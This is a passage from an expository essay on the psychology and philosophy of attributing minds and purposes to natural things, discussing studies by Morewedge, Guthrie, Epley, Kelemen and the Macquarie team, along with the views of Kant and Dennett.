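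Speed also affects how far people see a mind in something. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), asked 240 people to rate animals, plants, a rock and human beings on two 115-millimetre lines. One measured speed, from "does not move at all" to "moves faster than the eye can see", and the other measured how far the thing appeared to have a mind. These are the average ratings for the plants and the rock, with humans for comparison.

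| Rated thing | Speed of movement (mm) | Appears to have a mind (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 | 108 |
| Venus flytrap | 40 | 32 |
| Sunflower | 23 | 11 |
| Vine | 20 | 18 |
| Rock | 13 | 6 |

The closer a thing's speed was to a human's, the more mind people attributed to it. This was also true when only animals were compared. Very fast animals, like very slow ones, were rated as having less mind, and the weight of an animal's brain did not predict its rating. Plants differ from people in many ways besides speed, so we can't conclude from the table that a sunflower scores so low because it is slow. The researchers suggest that plants in a time-lapse film might seem to grow towards sunlight because they desire it, but they did not test this.

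Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports a study in which people tended to see moving shapes as social but disagreed about which displays were social. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features change how social a display looks, in a way that is stable within each person but differs between people. If the same display looks like a chase to one person and like random movement to another, some of the difference must lie in the viewers.

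### Guthrie's bear and boulder

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), argued that people readily see agents because wrongly seeing one is safer than missing one. A walker in the woods sees a dark shape that could be a bear or a boulder. Mistaking a boulder for a bear does little harm, but mistaking a bear for a boulder may be fatal, so it is safer to assume a bear. Guthrie (2015), in *Religion and Art*, compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer who is wrong loses little and one who is right gains enormously.

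To illustrate the bet with invented numbers, suppose stepping around a dark shape takes 1 unit of effort, walking up to a bear does harm equal to 1,000 units, and 2 in every 100 shapes are bears.

- A walker who always steps round pays 100 × 1 = 100 units over 100 sightings.
- A walker who never steps round pays 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 units.

The cautious walker has treated 98 boulders as bears and is still 1,900 units better off. Caution is better whenever the chance of a bear multiplied by the harm of meeting one is greater than the effort of stepping round, which here means any chance above 1 in 1,000. Natural selection could therefore favour animals that readily take objects for bears, even if they are usually wrong.

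But a walker who is 98 per cent sure that the shape is a boulder can still step round it without believing that it is a bear. To explain the mistaken belief as well as the caution, Guthrie's argument needs another premise, perhaps that an immediate impression of a bear gets people moving faster than a calculation would.

The argument also fits stones and plants less well than it fits bears. A stone dropped in daylight is not ambiguous, and a person who sees no aims in a sunflower comes to no harm. The argument can explain these cases only if a habit that developed for dealing with animals and other people carries over to things for which it is useless. Morewedge and colleagues' results limit this carry-over, since people attributed less mind to things that moved much faster or slower than humans do. The researchers' explanation is that people gain little from reading the mind of something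 too fast to escape or slow enough to walk around.

Fields accepts that evolution might produce such a bias but objects that this doesn't explain how the bias works or why it lasts into adulthood. He proposes that it comes from the way people keep track of objects. Someone who finds a cup on a different shelf has to assume that something moved it in order to recognise it as the same cup. Infants understand only agents and visible pushes as causes, so an unseen agent becomes the usual explanation for an unseen change. Thinking of a hidden mechanism instead takes experience and more mental effort. Fields suggests experiments that could test this hypothesis.

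### The three-factor theory

People project their own minds onto things more at some times than at others, though Guthrie's argument makes projection sound constant. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that it depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much a person needs to understand and predict the thing, and how much the person needs company.

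People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they start from that knowledge when they interpret other things, especially things that look or move like a person. In Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment, which fits this view, 63 students watched short films of robots, toy figures and an animation. Each student saw some films slowed down, some sped up and some at about the pace of human movement, and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the figures seemed. The same figures got higher ratings at the human pace. Only the speed changed, which makes this a better test than comparing sunflowers with people, who differ in many other ways.

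Waytz and colleagues reported experiments on the need to predict in 2010. In one, participants read descriptions that made gadgets, such as an alarm clock on wheels, sound either unpredictable or under the owner's control. They attributed more of a mind to the gadgets that sounded unpredictable. In another experiment, participants who had thought of a thing in human terms then found it easier to understand and predict. These results support Hume's suggestion about uncertainty, although an unpredictable alarm clock is much less frightening than famine or disease.

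Epley and colleagues tested the need for company as an explanation in 2008. They showed participants film clips that made them feel lonely, frightened or neither, then asked them to choose words describing a pet they knew. Those who had watched the lonely clip were more likely to choose words such as "thoughtful" and "considerate". The frightening clip did not do this, so the cause was not bad feelings in general. But a dog has some kind of mental life, so calling it considerate is a smaller step than saying that a stone wants something.

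No one in these experiments rated a falling stone, and the theory gives little reason to expect a high rating. A stone doesn't look like a person, its fall is easy to predict, and few people would look to it for companionship. The theory applies better to illness, because the course of an illness is uncertain and the patient badly needs to know how it will develop. If the theory is right, patients should be especially likely to say that an infection is trying to get into the lungs.

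### Wishes without feelings

People often say that a stone wants to fall or that a plant wants light, but they seldom say that the stone is impatient or that the plant is disappointed on a cloudy day. Hume's version of projection doesn't explain this difference. If people transfer to every object the qualities they know best in themselves, they should attribute feelings as well as wishes to stones and plants.

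A better explanation is that different cues prompt different attributions. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) compares thirteen ways researchers have divided up this kind of reasoning and concludes that people have separate mental systems for ordinary physical events, for designed things such as tools and body parts, for creatures that pursue basic goals, and for creatures that also have beliefs. A shoot that bends towards a window might then trigger the system for basic goals without bringing in the rest of human psychology.

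Heider and Simmel's results suggest that viewers also need to see a success or a setback before they attribute feelings to a thing. Thirty-four of the 36 women in the second group said that the large triangle broke the house because it was angry or thwarted after the other two shapes had escaped. Eight said that the small triangle and the disc were happy when they had shut the large one in. A falling stone's movement shows the viewer an end point and very little else. The stone has no setbacks while it falls freely, and a stone on a ledge just sits there.

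The contrast between wishes and feelings has many exceptions, and it is an everyday impression that none of these studies measured. Philosophers attributed horror to matter, and sailors talk of an angry sea. The magazine Pacific Standard collected comments from people who feel sorry for household objects, including one who had cried as a child when the family replaced its microwave. The need for company may explain some of these cases, since people live with a microwave for years but not with a falling stone. The general claim that people see themselves in everything is too broad to predict the pattern, so the projection view can account for it only by giving separate causes for attributing wishes and attributing feelings.

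### Explaining a belief does not refute it

A belief can come from a habit of mind and still be true. People use their knowledge of themselves to work out what their neighbours want, and their neighbours do want things. Showing that people project their own minds onto stones and plants therefore doesn't prove that stones and plants have no aims. Spinoza came close to treating it as proof. He wrote that he hardly needed to show that final causes are human inventions, since his account of how the prejudice arose had already made it fairly plain. He also had further arguments, drawn from his theory of God, and he needed them to support that conclusion.

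Explaining why people have an impression can show that the impression isn't evidence for what it suggests. If a walker takes every dark shape for a bear, and so shouts "bear" at 98 boulders and 2 bears, a companion who hears a shout learns nothing about whether that shape is a bear. The chance that it is remains 2 in 100. Likewise, if people would get the impression that a stone wants to fall whether or not it did, their impression is no evidence either way.

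To show that people are wrong to attribute an aim to something, someone has to study the thing itself. Varella gives the example of stones in Death Valley, California, whose movement looks purposeful but isn't. The stones leave long, nearly straight tracks across flat ground, as if they had chosen the shortest route somewhere. Researchers settled the matter by discovering that thin sheets of melting ice and light winds move them.

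Heider and Simmel's film is a more awkward case because the two psychologists deliberately arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase. Viewers were right to see a plan and were mistaken only if they attributed it to the triangles.

Some of the cues that prompt projection are also reasonably good evidence of something real. The infants in Csibra's study expected the block to head for its target after they had seen it get there by two routes, and reaching the same end by different routes is a large part of what makes a process goal-directed. Bruni, Plebe and Perconti argue more generally that anthropomorphism is not simply a logical mistake and that the human mind can be a useful model in science. A plant shoot might not seem to do anything at ordinary speed, but a person who watches it in a time-lapse film may say that it is trying to reach the window. That person may be wrong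 that the shoot wants to get there but right that it keeps correcting its course.

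## The view that purpose is the mind's default explanation

Deborah Kelemen has tried to explain why a stone might seem to have a purpose, whereas projection theories explain why it might seem to have a mind. In her view, children learn early that people act for reasons and make things to use, and when they have no other explanation for a rock or a river, they assume that it is for something too. She calls this habit promiscuous teleology because it extends to natural things of every kind. She argues that schooling teaches people to suppress the habit but doesn't replace it. If she is right, the habit should be strong in young children everywhere, and it should also appear in adults who have had little schooling, have lost what they learned, or must answer too quickly to think.

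### How the habit might begin

Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, starts from the observations that infants at around their first birthday expect people and animals to pursue goals, and that they pay attention to how people use objects to reach those goals. Most lifeless objects around a baby, such as spoons and diapers, are there because somebody uses them. A few years later, the child knows little about how rivers form but a great deal about what everyday objects are for, and may conclude that a river has water in it so that people can swim.

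Piaget thought that young children believe people made everything, and that they grow out of this. Kelemen disagrees on both points. Preschoolers already know that people make tools but not clouds, though they may suppose that someone else made the clouds. In a study she cites, American children aged six to eight, from both fundamentalist Christian and non-religious families, were most likely to favor the idea that God made natural objects.

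Kelemen leaves open whether children really think of the natural world as designed. They might appeal to purpose only when someone asks them a question they can't answer, and otherwise treat rocks as plain physical objects. If they do think of nature as designed, they should see a river too dirty to drink from as broken, like a refrigerator that no longer cools food. A later experiment by Cara DiYanni and Kelemen supports this second possibility. They told five- and six-year-olds about natural things that had stopped being useful, such as a mountain that nobody could climb, and the children judged that these things were broken and needed repair or replacement.

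The psychologist Frank Keil proposed that children look for purposes in living things but not in stones from the start. He showed children either a plant or an emerald and asked why it was green. Second graders, who are about eight, preferred a purpose for the plant and a physical cause for the emerald. Kelemen objected that his purpose answers used the phrase "helps there be more of them". People normally talk about helping only living things, so the children may have been responding to the word "helps" and not to the idea of purpose.

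In early work, Kelemen asked preschoolers what various things were for, and they answered that clouds were for raining and lions were for going in the zoo. These answers might only have described uses, which adults distinguish from reasons a thing exists, as Joo and colleagues showed with manufactured objects. So Kelemen ran a second study in which two characters disagreed about, for example, a tiger. One said it was made for something, such as walking and being seen at a zoo. The other said these were just things a tiger could do. Preschoolers tended to agree that things of all kinds were made for something, while adults agreed only about manufactured things and parts of the body.

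### The pointy-rocks studies

In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* Kelemen asked people why things had certain properties, rather than what the things were for. She showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 university students four pairs of pictures, each with an unfamiliar prehistoric animal and something from its surroundings: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune or a green stone. For each picture, she offered one physical explanation and one based on purpose. The physical explanation for the pointy rock was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The purpose explanation was either that the points kept animals from sitting on the rock and smashing it, or that they let itchy animals scratch themselves. Participants chose the answer that made most sense to them, and could suggest their own.

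The children chose a purpose for the rocks, ponds, sand and stones much more often than the adults did. First graders, aged about seven, chose it on 71 per cent of trials, second graders on 75 per cent and fourth graders, aged about ten, on 57 per cent. The adults chose it on 11 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Children and adults differed much less over the animals, because both groups often accepted that a long neck helped an animal catch fish. That is a reasonable guess at why natural selection favoured it.

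To check whether the children had treated the task as a storytelling game, Kelemen tested a new group after a short lesson on how scientists think clouds form, with pictures of water warming, rising and cooling into droplets. She then asked them to think like scientists. First graders chose purposes on 68 per cent of trials and second graders on 72 per cent, as often as before. Fourth graders chose them on 44 per cent, no different from guessing, though the lesson had no statistically reliable effect overall.

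These results show a large difference between children and adults, but part of it may come from the answers they could choose from. Bits of stuff piling up could make a round rock as easily as a pointy one, so the physical answer doesn't explain why the rock is pointy. Adults accept it anyway because they recognise it as the right sort of explanation. A child who doesn't know that rocks are explained this way may prefer the purpose answer because it at least gives a use for the points. This can't be the whole reason, because Kelemen and DiYanni found that children also gave purposes in answer to open-ended questions.

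### Children in Britain and China

All these children were American, and the United States is unusually religious for a rich country. Children who often hear that God made the world for people could learn to look for purposes in rocks. To test this, Kelemen repeated the study, including the cloud lesson, with 48 children in West London (*British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, 2003). In surveys from around that time, 48 per cent of Americans said they attended religious services at least monthly, compared with 20 per cent of British people.

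The British children chose purposes for the non-living things on 59 per cent of trials and the American children on 61 per cent. The groups differed more over animals. American eight-year-olds often accepted that an animal had some feature for the benefit of others, such as a big body to shelter smaller animals, while British eight-year-olds mostly rejected this. Preferences for purpose were also closer to chance among British seven- and eight-year-olds than among Americans of the same ages. With 16 children of each age, the study could have missed a moderate effect of culture, but its results give no sign that American religion produces the habit by itself.

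Culture seems to matter more for adults. When Kelemen asked college-educated adults to write answers to questions such as "Why do thunderstorms occur?", Americans gave purposes for non-living things 23 per cent of the time and Britons 12 per cent. For animals the figures were 53 and 27 per cent. People who described themselves as more religious gave more purposes. Adults from the same American population had consistently chosen scientific answers on the pointy-rocks task, so adults may choose the physical answer partly because they can tell it is the expected one.

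Kelemen also tried a more direct lesson with 23 children in Boston. About half of them heard the original explanation of clouds. The rest also heard a question about why clouds have fluffy parts, with a purpose answer and a physical answer, and were told which one a scientist would choose. This almost told them the test answers, yet they then chose purposes on 77 per cent of trials, compared with 63 per cent for the other group. With groups this small the difference may be due to chance, but the extra lesson clearly didn't stop children from choosing purposes.

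Britain and the United States share a long Christian history, so China, which is officially atheist, is a harder test of this view. In one survey, 82 per cent of people there said they had no religious belief. In *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?*, Schachner, Zhu and colleagues (2017) showed the same pictures to 48 schoolchildren in Baoding, a city near Beijing, and to 16 adult students in Beijing. The children still accepted purposes for different kinds of natural things, though their acceptance declined from first to fourth grade. The adults accepted purposes only where science allows. A second experiment, on why natural things exist, had the same results.

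Schachner and colleagues conclude that the habit isn't solely a product of Western religion, which is a narrower claim than saying it is innate. Chinese, British and American children all grow up among manufactured objects and adults who explain what the objects are for, and that shared experience might be enough to teach the habit. Kelemen's theory gives such experience a large role.

### Adults with little schooling

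If children grow out of the habit as they gain experience, adults should lose it whether or not they went to school. To test this, Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, took the pointy-rocks pictures to a Romani community in central Romania. Sixteen of the adults had averaged less than six years of school, and most of them had never had a science lesson. Another 19 had attended for nearly twelve years. Many in the community worked in factories or construction and were used to foreigners and to answering questions, so the task was not especially strange to them.

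The adults with little schooling chose purposes for the non-living things on 58 per cent of trials, and their schooled neighbors did so on 16 per cent. The table compares them with the American and British participants, who had heard the cloud lesson first.

| Group | Participants | Purpose chosen for non-living things |
|---|---|---|
| American first graders | 16 | 68% |
| American second graders | 16 | 72% |
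| American fourth graders | 16 | 44% |
| American university students | 16 | 11% |
| British seven-year-olds | 16 | 60% |
| British eight-year-olds | 16 | 63% |
| British ten-year-olds | 16 | 56% |
| Romani adults with little schooling | 16 | 58% |
| Romani adults with more schooling | 19 | 16% |

The 58 per cent figure is not reliably different from 50, so the adults with little schooling may have been guessing. Casler and Kelemen reply that random guesses would not vary with schooling, whereas people chose fewer unscientific purposes the longer they had been at school (a correlation of −0.59). But the same correlation would appear if people with little schooling guessed and people with more schooling knew the answer. Casler and Kelemen argue more convincingly that the adults with little schooling understood the task and had preferences, because they chose useful purposes for animals' own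 features, such as feet that keep their owner from slipping, at a rate above chance (64 per cent). These adults could still have been guessing about the rocks, but even then the study would show that growing up is not enough to make a person reject purposes for rocks, since they were aged 18 to 67 and age did not predict their answers.

Schooling might have suppressed the habit in their neighbors or replaced it with a better understanding of rocks. Casler and Kelemen admit that their results fit both possibilities. As evidence of suppression, they cite a 2007 study by Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik of people with Alzheimer's disease, which erodes knowledge of physical causes. The patients had been to school and had presumably once known why it rains. They accepted and preferred purposes for natural things much more broadly than healthy people, young or old, did.

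This is what we would expect if the habit had always been there and knowledge had held it back. But Alzheimer's disease also damages memory, attention and judgment. A patient who has forgotten how rain forms, like a child who never learned, has to choose between an unfamiliar physical explanation and the simple idea that it rains so that plants have water. The patient may be coming up with the purpose explanation anew, without ever having suppressed it.

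Another possibility is that adults accept a purpose as an explanation only when they think it helped to bring the thing about. This condition is close to Larry Wright's formula for functions. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) reports this result from the first of five experiments, though even when the condition was met, not everyone accepted the explanation. The later experiments showed that the process also has to follow a predictable pattern. On this account, adults reject "mountains exist for climbing" because they believe that climbing had no part in making mountains.

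A child could follow the same rule and reach a different answer. If God made rivers so that animals could drink, then "rivers exist so that animals can drink" is a good explanation. Lombrozo and Carey note that, in Kelemen's later work, the natural things for which children accepted purposes tended to be the ones they thought someone had made. Such children are mistaken about where rivers come from, and once a teacher corrects them, they should have no reason to go back to explaining rivers by purpose. If Kelemen is right, however, educated adults should go back to such explanations whenever they lack the time to stop themselves.

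### The time-pressure test

Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset tested this in 2009. They showed groups of adults statements on an overhead screen and asked them to mark each one true or false. Some saw each statement for 3.2 seconds, some for 5 seconds and some for as long as they liked. Some statements gave scientifically wrong purposes for natural things. Others were clearly true or clearly false, to check whether people could read and judge at that speed. Hurried participants accepted more of the wrong purposes. One weakness of the method was that participants could still tick boxes after a statement had disappeared.

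In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested how people judge purpose statements when given only 3.2 seconds to answer. Their main participants were 80 physical scientists, including physicists, chemists and geologists, but they also tested college students and humanities professors. All three groups accepted more wrong purposes when hurried. Errors rose by 14 percentage points on purpose statements but only 3 on control statements. Because geologists know that rocks don't form for a purpose, the result looked like strong evidence that the habit of assuming purposes persists even in people who know better.

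Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, ran the test in Mandarin with 105 students in Beijing. They set the time limit at 5.3 seconds because a trial had shown that readers needed that long. Hurried students made 14 percentage points more errors on purpose statements and 6 more on controls, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The Chinese students accepted fewer incorrect purpose statements overall than Western students, who on average accept more than half of them. Rottman and colleagues suggest that a secular culture helps people suppress the habit but does not remove it. They also mention an unpublished attempt of their own to repeat the time-pressure effect, which failed.

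Some of the purpose statements are more wrong than others. "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light" describes a real effect of the ozone layer but gives it as the reason the layer exists. "Birds transfer seeds in order to help plants germinate" is wrong about the birds, but many plants have fruit because birds that ate it spread their seeds. "Finches diversified in order to survive" sounds like a loose summary of natural selection. To mark any of these false, a reader has to notice that "in order to" means more than "with the result that", and someone with three seconds to answer may well miss the difference. An error could therefore reflect careless reading rather than belief in a plan.

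### Whether haste uncovers beliefs or causes mistakes

Psychologists at Macquarie University in Australia have argued that the time-pressure test doesn't show a hidden belief in purpose, as its users think, because people make more mistakes of every kind when they hurry. The test is evidence for such a belief only if haste increases errors on purpose statements more than on other false statements. Otherwise it would equally show that people secretly believe one of the false control statements, that people smoke in order to get lung cancer.

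Earlier researchers had combined accuracy on true and false control statements into one average. The Macquarie team separated them because people under mental strain become more inclined to say yes, which helps them with true statements and so can hide how much worse they do on false ones. In the team's first study, 273 people recruited online judged 98 statements, either at their own pace or within 3.2 seconds each. The table shows the results for those who passed the team's checks. "Accuracy" for purpose statements and plainly false statements means the share that people correctly rejected.

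| | Purpose statements | Plainly false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at leisure | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy within 3.2 seconds | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Raw drop | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Drop in standard deviations (*d*) | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| Odds of a correct answer | from 1.6 to 0.8 | from 19 to 6.1 |
| Drop in log-odds | 0.69 | 1.13 |

The raw drop is nearly twice as large for purpose statements, and earlier studies had reported this kind of comparison. The standardised drop, *d*, divides the raw drop by the standard deviation, which measures how much people typically differ from one another. People varied widely in how many purpose statements they rejected, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so *d* is 0.17 ÷ 0.22, or roughly 0.8. Almost everyone rejected most of the plainly false statements, with a standard deviation of about 0.085, so *d* for those statements is about 1. By this measure, haste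 had a larger effect on the plainly false statements, and the team found the difference between the two effects statistically significant.

Log-odds give the same ranking for a different reason. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Haste halved these odds for purpose statements, from about 1.6 (0.62 ÷ 0.38) to about 0.8 (0.45 ÷ 0.55). For plainly false statements, it cut them to about a third, from 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) to about 6 (0.86 ÷ 0.14). In natural logarithms, these are drops of 0.69 and 1.13. Log-odds take into account that accuracy has little room to vary near 95 per cent, and that a fall from there to 86 per cent means nearly three times as many mistakes.

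The comparison by *d* weakens Kelemen's case less than it seems to. *d* is smaller for purpose statements because people differ so much in how many they accept, and that variation doesn't reduce the effect of haste on each person. Comparing log-odds is fairer, but the result depends on how haste causes errors, and two simple assumptions about this lead to opposite conclusions when applied to the same averages.

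- Suppose that hurried people fail to take in some statements and answer "true" to those. Failing on about one statement in ten would lower accuracy on the plainly false ones from 0.95 to 0.86. It would lower accuracy on purpose statements only from 0.62 to 0.56. They fell to 0.45, so haste would be doing something extra to purpose statements, as Kelemen predicts.
- Suppose instead that haste makes every false statement harder to reject by the same amount of log-odds. A drop of 1.13 would take accuracy on purpose statements from 0.62 to about 0.35. They fell only to 0.45, so there would be no extra effect to explain.

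Neither assumption is quite right, because neither allows for hurried people also rejecting more of the *true* statements (accuracy on these fell from 0.95 to 0.90). Better controls would settle the question. These would be false statements unrelated to purpose that people at leisure accept as often as the purpose statements, about 38 per cent of the time. If haste increased acceptance of purpose statements more than of these, Kelemen would have good evidence. The plainly false controls were far too easy for this, as people at leisure accepted only 5 per cent of them.

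A second study, with 250 Australian undergraduates, found the same pattern. Haste lowered accuracy from 0.61 to 0.40 on purpose statements (*d* = 0.96) and from 0.95 to 0.85 on plainly false ones (*d* = 1.48). The raw effect of haste on purpose statements is therefore one of the more dependable findings in this field. The Macquarie team disputes only the inference from this effect to a hidden belief.

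### Who drops out, and how long people take

Researchers also have to exclude anyone who gets too many control statements wrong or runs out of time too often, and this happens far more to people in a hurry. In its first study, the Macquarie team excluded 62 hurried participants and 11 unhurried ones, which left 100 in each group. In its second, it excluded 76 hurried participants and 6 unhurried ones. The remaining groups are no longer a random split of the people who took part.

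The people left out did worse on a test of seven trick questions. In the first study, they got 2.4 right on average, compared with 3.6 for those who stayed in. One question says that Emily's father has three daughters, the first two named April and May, and asks for the third daughter's name. Many people answer June, but it is Emily. People who do badly on such questions also tend to accept more explanations based on purpose, so removing them from the hurried group probably made the effect of haste look smaller than it was. The flaw therefore makes the size of the effect hard to trust, but it doesn't account for the effect itself.

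The team then looked at how long people took to answer when they had no time limit. If accepting a purpose is the mind's default and rejecting it takes an extra step, rejections should be slower. In the first study, people took an average of 4.46 seconds to reject a wrong purpose and 4.35 seconds to accept one, a difference well within what chance could produce. The team found no difference in the second study either, or when they checked only the statements on which people were about evenly divided. This result challenges the idea of suppression more directly than the comparison with false controls does, because it doesn't depend on which scale researchers choose.

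This evidence isn't decisive, though, because most of those four and a half seconds went on reading, and variation between people and statements could hide a brief suppression. The Macquarie team proposes a compromise in which educated adults hold both purpose-based and physical explanations, and either can come to mind without effort. If so, Kelemen could be right that schooling doesn't erase purpose-based explanations, but wrong that people have to suppress them. A geologist in a hurry wouldn't automatically fall back on purpose, since the physical explanation would come just as quickly.

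Other attempts to find this suppression have had mixed results. In the first Macquarie study, people who did well on the trick questions accepted fewer wrong purposes (a correlation of −0.41), and some psychologists take this to show that they were stopping themselves from giving an intuitive answer. But the same people were also better at rejecting plainly false statements, with a correlation of almost the same size (0.41), so they may just have been more careful. In Beijing, Rottman and colleagues used the Stroop test, which measures the ability to hold back a ready response by having people name the color of the ink while ignoring the color word it spells. Students who did well on it were no better at rejecting purposes, but students who knew more biology and geology were. These results fit the idea that knowledge matters, but don't support the idea that people need self-control to use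 it.

In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) asked whether the habit of assuming purpose affects judgments about people, since someone who assumes that outcomes are intended might blame a person for an accident. In one of their stories, a woman puts what she thinks is sugar in a friend's coffee, but it is poison and the friend dies. In their first study, students with two seconds to respond accepted an average of 5.9 of nine statements that gave a wrong purpose, while students who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.5. Haste had its usual effect, but the researchers compared only the purpose statements, so the result doesn't answer the Macquarie objection.

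Davenport and Coley also had some students read a short text about teleology and its right and wrong uses, to get them thinking in terms of purpose. These students instead accepted fewer wrong purposes than the others (4.7 against 5.6). An adult who has just read about the mistake can apparently avoid it, unlike the Boston children after their lesson on clouds. In their second study, people who accepted more purposes judged accidental harm a little more harshly (a correlation of 0.25), but Davenport and Coley did not find the other links they had predicted. Everyone who read about an accident understood that the person had not meant any harm. Davenport and Coley concluded that the habit of seeing purposes is unlikely to have a strong influence on such judgments.

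### What a thing is for, and what it wants

People in these studies were asked what natural things are for, but not what those things want. One of the Macquarie team's statements was "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides". A person could accept it without supposing that the moon wants anything. They might believe that God put the moon there, that nature somehow keeps itself in balance, or merely that the moon does control the tides. Some researchers think that such answers express how things depend on one another and have nothing to do with design. The closest that the children Kelemen tested came to attributing wishes was the first graders' preference for the explanation that a rock's points protect it. This explanation implies that the rock can be harmed, but not that it wants to avoid harm.

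Kelemen argues that people's grasp of purpose grows out of their grasp of intention, so her theory predicts that people who attribute wishes to things will also attribute purposes to them. The Macquarie studies measured how readily people see human qualities in other things, using a questionnaire that included questions about childhood toys and items such as "I sometimes feel that the sea can be angry". People with higher scores accepted more wrong explanations based on purpose, with a correlation of 0.18 in the first study and 0.19 in the second. Squaring these figures shows that anthropomorphism accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in how many such explanations people accept. The questionnaire is a rough measure, so the true link may be stronger. Belief in God was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and one of 0.08 in the second that was too small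 to distinguish from chance.

If seeing purposes in nature and seeing wishes in it were the same habit, the correlation between them would be much higher. Many people must accept purposes for the moon and the ozone layer without feeling that the sea is angry. The default view is therefore better supported for "rain falls so that plants can grow" than for "the stone wants to reach the ground". A stone's fall is also hard to explain on this view, because a child can easily think of a use for a river or a pointy rock, but would find it much harder to think of one for a stone's fall.

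## The view that goal words are shorthand and not beliefs

According to the shorthand view, a person who says that a stone wants to reach the ground usually means only that it will fall if nothing holds it up. This would explain why people who know exactly how something works still say what it "wants", and why they don't otherwise treat it as if it had wants.

Biologists often talk this way. Betz and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Construal-Consistent Instructor Language in the Undergraduate Biology Classroom*, collected recordings of 90 classes from 18 courses at two American universities. In every class they found wording that framed biology in terms of humans, purposes or hidden essences. Human-centred wording was the most common, but this category includes human examples as well as human traits given to other things. They think the instructors probably didn't explicitly hold the mistaken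 ideas such wording can suggest, and note that the wording alone doesn't show what an instructor meant or what the students understood.

Some goal words have a sense that never involved a mind. Robert Boyle wrote that two slabs of marble fell apart in a vacuum, "wanting that pressure of air" that had held them together. Taber quotes the phrase in *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking* as an example of a scientist's metaphor, but in Boyle's English "wanting" commonly meant "lacking", so it may not be a metaphor. Gardeners still say a plant wants water when they mean it lacks water.

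### Kant's "as if"

Immanuel Kant argued for a version of this view in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He thought purpose was a useful guide for people who study plants and animals, but not something they could claim to have discovered there. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020) explain in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?* that Kant saw both a similarity and a difference between organisms and manufactured things. A tree and its leaves depend on each other, like the parts of a machine, because the tree produces the leaves and would die if it kept losing them. But a tree can also produce other trees, while a watch can't make another watch.

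Kant distinguished constitutive concepts, which we use to describe what an object is, from regulative ones, which we use to guide how we investigate it. He held that the idea of a natural purpose is only regulative. "Treat this organ as if it were there for something" is an instruction, so it can be helpful or unhelpful but not true or false.

William Harvey's work on the circulation shows how such an instruction can help. According to Boyle, Harvey said he first thought of the circulation when he noticed that the valves in the veins let blood flow only towards the heart. He asked what valves placed like that could be for, and the answer gave him a hypothesis to test. Harvey did believe nature had placed the valves there by design, but an anatomist who was only pretending to believe it could have asked the same question and tested the same hypothesis with the same experiments.

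Kant did not think that people could adopt or drop this way of thinking at will. De Smedt and De Cruz connect this with his account of other errors of reason, which he compared to the way the moon looks larger near the horizon, even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. So a Kantian biologist, unlike someone who uses "wants" as a mere abbreviation, still has the impression of purpose and has to discount it.

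Kant's account also leaves out falling bodies. Newton's physics, which Kant admired, explains a fall by general laws, so a physicist has no need to treat a falling body as if it had a purpose. Kant thought organisms were different, and that it was absurd to hope for "another Newton" who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that involve no intention. Scholars disagree about whether Darwin's theory would have satisfied him.

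### Dennett's chess computer

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar argument about prediction, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the thing's material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the person assumes that the thing will work as it was designed to, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the person treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and asks what would be rational for it to do.

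The intentional stance is useful, for example, for predicting a chess computer's moves. Nobody could trace the currents in its circuits or work through its program by hand fast enough to predict its next move. But a player who assumes that the computer wants to win, and knows where the pieces are, can expect it to take an undefended queen unless doing so would lead to a greater loss. The prediction will usually be right, and the player can make it without deciding whether the machine feels anything.

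A thermostat can also be described this way. It "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 17, so it turns on the heating. The intentional stance saves very little work here, because anyone can learn the mechanism in a minute. Dennett's extreme example is the lectern in a lecture hall, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, which everyone already knew.

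Like the lectern, a stone is just as easy to predict without goal words. Anybody can predict that it will fall without supposing that it wants to reach the ground. If goal words are tools for prediction, we should expect people to use them mostly for complicated things and hardly ever for stones. Dennett's argument therefore explains why the words are useful, but someone who defends the shorthand view of stones has to add that people carry a handy phrase over to cases where it doesn't help them predict anything.

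Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of what a system does, and no simpler method would do as well, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, since there is nothing more to having them. On his view, a person who says that a chess computer wants to win is using a convenient phrase, but the statement may also be true.

### Purpose from the animal's side

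People who use these phrases as tools usually have another explanation available. Young children and adults with little schooling often don't, and they most readily accepted purposes for rocks and clouds in Kelemen's experiments. *Teleological reasoning about nature*, a 2013 paper by the psychologists ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, argued that even these answers need not express a belief in design. Someone who says that rain is for plants to drink may be describing, from the plants' perspective, how they depend on rain.

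This view began with two paradoxes. The first is that schoolchildren should confuse living things with manufactured objects when asked about purpose, even though infants can tell animals from such objects and young children reason surprisingly well about living things. The second is that Indigenous people without Western schooling can know more about their local ecology than most Western-educated adults do, which is hard to explain if people need that schooling to stop making this mistake.

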